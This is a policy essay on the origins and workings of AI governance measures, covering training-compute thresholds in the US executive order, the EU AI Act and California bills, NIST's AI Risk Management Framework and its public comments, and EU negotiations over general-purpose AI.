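Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, based their case for governing AI through computing power on this difference. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A government can stop someone from obtaining chips much more easily than from reading a paper. Officials can count the chips and work out how much computing they can do. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that print their circuits.

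Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use compute to see who was building what, to steer resources towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules. They disagreed among themselves about which of these uses were wise. They also warned that controls could invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

### From a 2018 chart to the export controls

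The paper came out after Executive Order 14110, but the idea was older. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many operations had gone into well-known AI systems. It found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They would have grown only sevenfold if they had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips. Later estimates put the doubling time at about six months.

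The OpenAI team called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with algorithms and data. They also thought the compute used to train a single model was the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models were. These two observations supply most of the argument for a threshold, but the team didn't propose one. Their policy advice was to consider giving academic researchers more money. 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* lists the authors, including Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Girish Sastry, who later led the 2024 paper.

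CSET, the Georgetown think tank, connected this trend to the chip industry. In 2020 Benjamin Buchanan described data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad", and Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published a guide to AI chips. By May 2022 CSET had also published its own *AI and Compute*, which examined how much longer OpenAI's trend could last. People interested in the long-term effects of AI also read this work. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an online summary of research with data up to 2021, recommended Khan and Mann's guide as an introduction.

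On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US government banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI. It also restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own chips. The controls exempted consumer products such as gaming chips. The government updated the controls a year later.

The controls drew directly on earlier work, since Buchanan had left CSET for the White House and helped design them. But the surge played no part in this, and the main purpose of the controls was to slow China's technological and especially military progress. Whether they have achieved even that is disputed. Sastry and colleagues reported stockpiling in China, serious doubts about enforcement, and worries that the controls would push Chinese companies to make better chips themselves, though others pointed out that China had long been trying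 to do so.

### Two thresholds

Executive Order 14110 applied the idea to American companies. It required them to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. These thresholds were interim, and the commerce secretary was supposed to replace them and keep the new ones up to date.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American order and imposes heavier duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose "systemic risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares the two thresholds. The American order only required companies to report to the government, while the EU Act requires developers to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The American threshold came first, so EU negotiators could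 have borrowed the idea, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

### Working out the numbers

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

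Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the American one. The developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters.

Cost depends on the chips. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

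| Threshold | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (US, biological data) | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 (US) | 69 million | $140 million |

At that rate, 25,000 chips would take almost four months to reach 10^26. The cost covers only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. Even without those expenses, it was high enough that the 10^26 threshold affected only very rich companies, at least at 2023 prices. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied only to models that passed this threshold and also cost at least $100 million to train. At first, the cost condition would have excluded few models above the threshold.

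The biological threshold is much cheaper to reach, and a well-funded university laboratory could afford it. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, supported thresholds in general but doubted this one because at least one model had already passed it, many researchers might routinely use that much compute, and a developer could escape the definition by adding enough non-biological data. Heim thought older safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would probably do more good.

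News reports sometimes confused the 10^26 total with a speed. Both CIO Dive and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gave it as operations per second, a speed that would require about 250 billion of the chips in the example. The order's threshold for computing clusters was a speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that just met it could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its theoretical maximum, or in about five weeks at one-third efficiency. OpenAI usually assumed one-third efficiency in 2018 when it had to estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time.

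### Who chose 10^26?

No public document shows who chose the figure of 10^26 FLOP. It appeared nearly four months before the order, in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They used it in two examples and wrote that they had no "definite recommendation". In the first example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would count as potentially dangerous. In the second, models trained with less would be exempt, so that academics and small companies could be sure the rules didn't apply to them.

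Jeff Alstott of RAND, which helped draft the order, suggested the same figure to the Senate that September. He may have taken the figure from Anderljung and colleagues, or they may all have taken it from another source.

It's also quite possible that several people arrived at the number separately. According to the CIO Dive report, a senior official said the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a White House briefing. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that an official had said the threshold would probably catch the next generation of systems. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, by an outside estimate. Anyone who wanted a round number just above that would probably have picked 10^26.

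*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the 10^26 figure arbitrary. It was arbitrary in that nobody had shown that danger begins there, though the officials had a reason for choosing it.

The order's use of training compute probably drew on earlier research. OpenAI and CSET had established the measure before 2023, and people who knew that work helped the White House. The specific threshold seems to date from 2023, so it can't count as part of that earlier work.

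### Checks on cloud customers

Under the 2022 export controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them from a cloud provider. In 2023 Lennart Heim, Janet Egan, Jess Whittlestone and others proposed closing this gap with "know your customer" checks like those banks do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, so a government would need the cooperation of only a few companies. A provider can also tell how much computing power a customer uses without looking at the customer's model or data.

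Section 4 of the order directed the Commerce Department to propose such rules. American providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a model above 10^26 operations on a large cluster. The providers' foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities and keep records of details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

The legal basis for these rules came from outside AI safety. Their text in AGORA refers repeatedly to Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. The researchers added the idea of applying customer checks to AI training. Alstott had also recommended these checks, so the idea could have reached the government through RAND, and the rules probably drew on the researchers' proposals. But those proposals date from 2023, after the surge began.

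The Commerce Department published draft rules in January 2024. It had not issued a final version when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

### Better algorithms, later training and distillation

Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. More compute reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but its effect on particular skills is much less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic. Performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and nobody could have predicted that from the compute figure.

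Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms effectively double a developer's compute every nine months. If that rate held, the compute needed to train a given model would fall tenfold in about 30 months. A model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would need only 10^25 by the spring of 2026. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested lowering the threshold automatically, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation.

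Heim didn't think the threshold had to fall that fast, because society may also get better at coping with models of a given ability. He added that by watching the largest models, a government learns what smaller ones will soon be able to do. This is a good argument for a reporting rule, since officials would have perhaps two and a half years to prepare before a model a tenth of the size caught up. It is a much weaker argument for a rule meant to prevent the release of dangerous models, because the rule wouldn't cover the smaller model.

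Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim estimated that the methods of 2024 could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. Heim proposed setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin and counting only the main run, since later training usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 10%.

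That last piece of advice now works poorly, because since late 2024 developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main training run and into letting models reason at length before they answer. The EU's method accounts for some of this because it counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, but it still leaves out the compute a model uses while answering users.

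In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". By the formula above, training a student with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would still be under a fifth of the threshold, although the student could have acquired some of the teacher's most worrying skills. For a compute threshold alone to cover the student, regulators would have to count some of the compute used to train the teacher.

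Other ways around the threshold are less practical. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might try to get similar performance while staying just below it. But developers already have a strong incentive to save compute because it is so expensive. They could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that no provider saw the full run. Heim thought the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers with enough spare chips, and would struggle to keep the arrangement secret.

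### A threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds generally accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Scharre, for example, called it a "crude proxy". They reply that a threshold only selects models for closer inspection. Heim compared it to the weight limits that decide which rules apply to a vehicle. A regulator needs a figure that everyone knows in advance to decide which models to examine, but what it then requires of developers should depend on the test results. Parameter counts are easier to game than compute, and nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists.

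Using computing power as a trigger is a good answer to people who worry that regulation will catch harmless models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under Biden's order, its developer would have had to send the government some reports but could have continued the work. SB 1047 would have required more, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, argued that the figure protected developers by excluding many models already known to be incapable of critical harm.

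It's a weaker answer to the objections about algorithms, later training and distillation, which all concern dangerous models that fall below the threshold and so never trigger an inspection. Regulators therefore need a second way to bring models under scrutiny, and someone has to keep revising the threshold. The EU Act lets the European Commission amend its figure as technology changes. Biden's order gave the commerce secretary the same job, but the order didn't last long enough for this to matter much.

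In the article that KSL republished, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded that thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but he thought it was "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing. That seems right, but it supports having some filter more than it supports the specific threshold of 10^26.

### Thresholds in late 2026

The US government no longer has a general reporting rule based on training compute, because Biden's thresholds ended with his order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave security agencies and other officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. NYU Stern Center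 for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers such a benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The benchmark measures something closer to the actual danger, but it covers only hacking, and a developer can't use a secret test to find out before training whether a model will be covered.

Two compute thresholds are in force. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has triggered legal duties since August 2025, and the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

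Nobody seems to have published a full count of the models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations or California's threshold of 10^26 for late 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). A constant growth rate between those dates would put about 65 models above the EU threshold in December 2026 and about 11 above California's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected ten above 10^26 by 2026. These forecasts date from the spring of 2025, and not every model above a threshold has legal duties, since the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large companies and the EU's apply only to models offered in Europe.

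Even a current count would involve some guesswork, because most leading companies don't disclose their training compute. To find models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looks for those that score as well on standard tests as models already known to be above it. The threshold was meant to use compute to predict a model's abilities, but outsiders are partly doing the reverse.

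## The NIST risk framework and the US executive order

Biden's executive order relied on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and also set a compute threshold. The threshold's history is obscure, but the framework's is unusually well documented because NIST published its drafts and the letters people sent about them. The framework is also the best example of a government doing useful preparation itself, before the surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT and with only a little help from AI safety groups.

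### Eighteen months of drafts

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Congress wanted NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to work with companies and other organisations on voluntary guidance for managing the risks of AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed a structure similar to that of the agency's older frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy.

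NIST asked for public input on an AI risk framework on 29 July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and released drafts in March and August 2022. On 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, it published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). ChatGPT neither prompted the framework nor sped it up, since NIST had already set early 2023 as the target in the concept paper.

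### Govern, map, measure, manage

NIST divides the framework's four functions into 72 desired outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines.

Under "map", the staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. They should also consider unintended uses, such as a parent asking about a child's dose. They should then know enough to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. Under "measure", they test the chatbot in realistic conditions, perhaps by counting how often it gets a dose wrong, and record any risks they can't measure. Under "manage", they rank the risks, decide whether to go ahead, and make sure someone can switch the chatbot off.

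"Govern" applies throughout. The hospital's leaders take responsibility for the decision, assign the jobs and decide how much risk they will accept. NIST doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so two hospitals could follow every step, find the same error rate and make opposite decisions.

### What the order did with it

Biden's order covered far more than safety, but one of its first instructions was for NIST to develop "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST had set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, four months before the order. According to NIST's *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, that group was already working on a "profile", a version of the framework for a particular use or technology.

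NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final version, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July, the last of the 270 days the order allowed. It covers 12 risks:

1. Help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. "Confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Leaks and misuse of personal data
5. Environmental costs
6. Harmful bias, and outputs that are all alike
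7. Poor relations between people and AI, such as trusting it too much
8. Misinformation and disinformation
9. Cyberattacks, including attacks on the AI system itself
10. Infringement of copyright and other intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Hidden faults in data and components from other suppliers

The rest is mostly a list of just over 200 suggested actions, which NIST matched to outcomes in the original framework.

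The list leaves out the AI safety field's largest worry, that people will lose control of very capable systems. NIST included only risks for which it thought there was already evidence, and set aside speculative ones from more advanced models. This was defensible for a manual that companies were supposed to use in 2024, but it left little room for the field's most distinctive ideas.

Some people in the field also thought NIST took the first risk too lightly. A critic quoted in *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, an online discussion of the April draft, called the draft's treatment of weapons blasé. NIST had cited a RAND study in which language models gave would-be attackers no more help than a web search. The critic objected that this finding applied only to models that a company runs on its own servers, not to models that anyone can download and alter. AISI later found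 that AI greatly helped non-experts write virus-recovery protocols, which suggests the critic was right to worry. Specialists did comment on the draft, including Apollo Research, the group behind the insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley (NIST, 2024).

The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and the White House budget office to draw on it when setting rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

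All of this is direct use of the government's own earlier work. NIST had taken 18 months to get from its first request for comments to version 1.0 of the framework, about twice the 270 days the order gave it for the companion. NIST could probably have produced the framework faster if a president had pressed it to, but doing both jobs in 270 days would have been hard.

### Who wrote to NIST

Anyone could send NIST comments, and few people in AI safety did. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has 106 entries from 2021. Five are from people or groups concerned mainly with AI safety or catastrophic risk:

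- researchers at UC Berkeley
- the Future of Life Institute
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank
- Dan Hendrycks and four other machine-learning researchers
- Aryeh Englander and three colleagues

CSET and DeepMind also replied, which makes seven on a generous count. The other replies came largely from technology companies, trade associations, universities and private individuals. Englander and Wang (2021) told NIST that it needed to be "proactively reaching out" to AI safety researchers, which suggests they didn't expect many of their colleagues to reply unprompted.

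In spring 2022, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Begging, Pleading AI Orgs to Comment on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* named ten organisations that ought to comment on the framework's first draft. Its main argument was that federal agencies often write NIST standards into their contracts, so companies that want to sell to the government have a reason to meet them, even when the standards are voluntary.

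NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries. Of the ten organisations, only OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, commented under their own names. A third, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, took part through its executive director, who signed the Berkeley letter. The three submissions from safety groups were GovAI's, the Berkeley letter and one from the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and CSET also made submissions. ARC and Redwood Research, which were on the forum's list, didn't comment, but the British taskforce wanted their help a year later.

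### Berkeley's letters

Anthony Barrett and several colleagues at Berkeley wrote to NIST the most persistently, in September 2021 and again about the concept paper and both drafts of the framework. Hendrycks, then a PhD student there, signed the letters about the drafts.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They wrote it in small pieces that companies could use alongside existing standards and that NIST could adopt or reject individually.

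Under this guidance, a developer would list unintended uses and possible misuses of its system. It would then look for anything that could turn an ordinary failure into a catastrophe, such as the same fault appearing in many essential services at once, an ability to improve AI algorithms, or a badly chosen goal. The guidance also covered human rights and incident reporting.

Barrett and colleagues thought other ideas would take longer, including a separate profile for general-purpose models. Under that profile, developers would increase training compute only in steps and test for unexpected abilities after each step.

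The letters show how NIST revised one passage. The 2021 concept paper mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", which was remarkable language for a standards agency at the time. NIST said it had taken account of the first round of comments, several of which had raised such risks.

The passage was missing from the March 2022 draft. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to restore it. They shrewdly appealed to consistency, pointing out that NIST's own 2012 guide to risk assessment already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

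The August draft didn't restore the passage, but it had a new sentence about stopping work on an AI system if, among other things, "catastrophic risks are present". In September, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep that sentence and proposed some smaller changes. In GovAI's April *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had asked for more emphasis on unlikely disasters and for new entries on misuse and alignment.

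| Request | Version 1.0 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risks and alignment (Berkeley, April) | Mentions catastrophic risks, but not the alignment of advanced AI | Partly |
| Keep the sentence about stopping work (Berkeley, September) | Keeps it, with small changes | Yes |
| Write that risk management "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks" (Berkeley, September) | Has the same words | Yes |
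| Add "abuse/misuse" to a passage on unexpected or adversarial use (Berkeley, September) | Has "use (or abuse or misuse)" | Yes |
| Make clear that safety testing comes before deployment (Berkeley, September) | Refers to the system "to be deployed", close to Berkeley's wording | Yes |
| Have developers identify other beneficial uses and possible misuses (Berkeley, September) | Adds "potentially beneficial uses" to the relevant outcome, but not misuses | Partly |
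| Plan a response to every identified risk, not only the most significant (Berkeley, September) | Covers risks "deemed high priority" | No |
| Add misuse to the characteristics of AI systems, and a principle on alignment with human values (GovAI, April) | Has neither | No |

### Did the letters make a difference?

The Berkeley researchers' suggestions probably influenced NIST's final text. The researchers quoted sentences from the August draft and suggested replacements, and four months later several of the replacements were in the final text, some almost word for word. Coincidence could explain one or two of these matches, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. NIST also used the phrase about risk management efforts that "will be enhanced" in a sentence on fairness, so an editor there may have had other reasons for liking it. Someone else may also have suggested the same changes.

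NIST therefore probably used earlier safety work in its edits, but most of the changes it accepted were minor. It took edits that improved a sentence without committing anyone to more work, and rejected or ignored most of the requests that would have changed what organisations have to consider.

The sentence about stopping matters more, but there is weaker evidence that safety researchers influenced it. NIST says organisations should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, "until risks can be sufficiently managed". ARC Evals proposed a similar idea to AI companies eight months later. The Berkeley researchers asked NIST to keep the sentence, but the public letters don't show who first suggested it. The sentence isn't binding, and organisations set their own tolerance for risk, so a developer can decide that its risks are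 acceptable.

The framework's main text also leaves out Berkeley's detailed guidance on catastrophic risks. In a February 2023 revision of their paper, Barrett and colleagues wrote that NIST had so far treated such risks as a challenge for the framework and given little detailed guidance on them. They had also asked NIST to list the paper in the Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for each outcome. They evidently expected it to be listed, because the revision opens with a note for readers "referred to this document" from two of the framework's outcomes. A listing would count as direct use, though adding a paper to a reading list takes an agency very little effort.

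NIST AI 600-1 only loosely resembles the general-purpose profile that Berkeley had proposed, since much of the 2024 document concerns matters such as copyright and obscene content. After ChatGPT, NIST would likely have known that people wanted guidance on generative AI even without a letter from 2022.

Safety groups don't seem to have had special access to NIST. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told NIST that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. NIST apparently read the comments it received and used what it could. If so, the organisations that ignored the forum's appeal missed a fairly easy chance to influence an official text when few others were writing to NIST about catastrophic risks.

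### Does a voluntary framework change anything?

A company can ignore NIST's framework without penalty, or adopt its vocabulary without changing its practices. NIST conceded much of this, writing that using the framework alone would not "provide the appropriate incentives" for good risk management. It left it to future evaluations to show whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

Public evidence of the framework's adoption is limited, and most of it shows that people know about the framework, not that they act on it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) mentions Japanese and Arabic translations and a State Department guide on AI and human rights. These don't show whether a company has ever cancelled or delayed a product because of what it found under "map" or "measure".

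The better reply to the criticism is that voluntary guidance can later gain legal force. Barrett and colleagues expected courts and insurers to treat following it as a sign of reasonable care, as can happen with NIST's cybersecurity framework. Colorado's AI law, as signed in 2024, went further. It required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to have a risk management programme, and NIST's AI framework was one of the standards for judging that programme. Following the framework could also help a company defend itself in court. The legislature later postponed the law.

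Texas passed a law in 2025 that names NIST AI 600-1. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with that document or another recognised framework. Both states thus gave companies a practical reason to follow NIST's work. But the framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company could qualify for this protection by documenting a risk thoroughly and then accepting it.

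### After the order

The NIST framework remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 because Congress had requested it separately, in a law from Trump's first term. NIST AI 600-1 was at greater risk because it fell under Trump's review of work done under the order.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. One of the framework's headings under "govern" concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce and is an obvious candidate for removal. Misinformation and climate change are more prominent in NIST AI 600-1, which lists false information and environmental impacts among its 12 risks. The plan didn't call for removing the sentence about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present.

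In August 2026, a notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. The Colorado and Texas laws both refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what counts as good practice under those laws without a vote by state legislators.

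## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

NIST had nearly finished its framework when ChatGPT came out, but the European Union was still writing its AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each had to adopt a position before settling their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Anyone who wanted rules for general-purpose AI could ask for an amendment, and several groups had been doing so for over a year.

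The Commission's proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. This works for a system with one intended purpose, but a model like GPT-3 can both write poems and rank job applicants. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating such a model this way to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

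Even earlier, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the Commission's expert group on AI, had proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a critical account of industry lobbying over the Act, nobody took him seriously.

### Requests before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, sent its comments to the Commission in August 2021. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* used GPT-3 as an example and asked for assessments to cover all of a system's intended uses. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), written from Cambridge the same month, asked for a broader power to add new systems to the high-risk list. The Future Society, an AI governance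 nonprofit, began studying general-purpose AI at about this time.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a new article to exclude general-purpose AI systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. This was the first official draft to mention general-purpose AI, and it did the opposite of what the institute wanted. Slovenia's explanation, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), defined these systems by functions such as image recognition, question answering and translation. One reader in the online discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* worried that the exclusion could cover all commercially relevant machine learning. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, Slovenia based its draft on discussions in the Council and written comments from 18 member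 states, so the idea most likely came from governments.

France took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion of general-purpose AI. Its draft of 13 May is in the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month, contained draft articles for legislators to use.

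| | Future of Life Institute | French draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that might have a high-risk use, except from small and medium-sized companies |
| Main duties | Full compliance on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and as much as possible of the other high-risk rules | Most of the high-risk rules, including risk management, data quality and documentation |
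| Misuse | Assess foreseeable misuse, and check regularly for new risks | Act on significant trends in misuse once they appear |
| Who checks compliance | An outside body | The company itself |
| Way out | None | Rule out high-risk uses in the instructions, in good faith |

Both texts gave duties to the original developer so that a small company building a product on someone else's model wouldn't have to carry the whole burden. This similarity doesn't establish that one text influenced the other, and neither does the shared wording. Both definitions list speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation, but that list came from the Slovenian draft. Both texts also number their articles 4a to 4c, but the institute already knew that France was thinking of moving the article to 4a. Several governments had also sent in suggestions, and the institute credited its argument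 about small companies to ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI.

The Czech presidency weakened the French text in September 2022. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) explains that general-purpose systems would stay in the law, but the Commission would decide later how the rules applied to them. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left these provisions unchanged. ChatGPT therefore did not influence their wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) blamed the postponement on American technology companies, which had lobbied hard against such rules.

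### ChatGPT reaches Parliament

Members of the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the question urgent. By March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted the Act to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". A year earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute, Voss had suggested a version of the institute's own proposal to cover general-purpose systems.

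Lobbyists met often with members of the European Parliament about AI in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings that members reported between January and mid-October, 67 of them in March. Of the 277, 185 were with companies or trade associations and only about one in ten were with civil society groups.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk and added Article 28b on "foundation models", which other developers adapt for many purposes. Makers of these models would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

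The duties for generative models were largely a response to ChatGPT and its competitors. The term "foundation model" came from a 2021 paper by Stanford University researchers, and Parliament largely followed the paper's definition. This was probably a use of earlier AI safety work, though the paper dealt as much with bias, copyright and monopoly as with the safety field's main worries. The Stanford group also kept in touch with the legislators. A day after the vote, it published an assessment of how far existing models met Parliament's requirements, and most fell well short.

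AI ethics researchers also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April, Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute and others published a brief against exempting it, with more than 50 signatories (AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*). Gebru had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter weeks before. The ethics and safety camps never made the kind of deal Stix and Maas had recommended, but they asked EU lawmakers for much the same thing.

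### The top tier

The final law has a separate tier for the most capable models, which is the part closest to the safety field's concerns. The idea has several possible sources. In early September 2023, Google told member states that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. On 27 September, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers, with the heaviest duties falling on about ten developers of cutting-edge models. Training compute would identify those models until there was a better measure.

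Three weeks later Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, circulated a plan with a tier for "very capable foundation models". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defined them as models whose abilities exceed the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Developers would have to give outside testers vetted by a new AI Office access to these models, and independent auditors would check the developers' compliance.

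Spain also wanted to use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. Its note credited the idea to unnamed "researchers" and "very recent research". That description fits The Future Society's blueprint, but it also fits other papers from that year, including *Frontier AI Regulation*. The Spanish plan probably drew on work from the safety field or close to it, but that work was written during the surge after ChatGPT. The plan came 13 days before Biden's executive order, so the EU didn't get the idea of a compute threshold from the published order.

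Companies disagreed about the tier. In a paper dated four days before the Spanish note, Microsoft argued that the Act should apply only to the most capable models. Google now asked negotiators to reject the tier, and Google (2023) called for voluntary codes to settle how to assess risks and which models to cover.

The most serious resistance came from governments. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded in May 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for its own company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, warned that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, German economy minister Robert Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is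 derailing the AI Act*. In November the three governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

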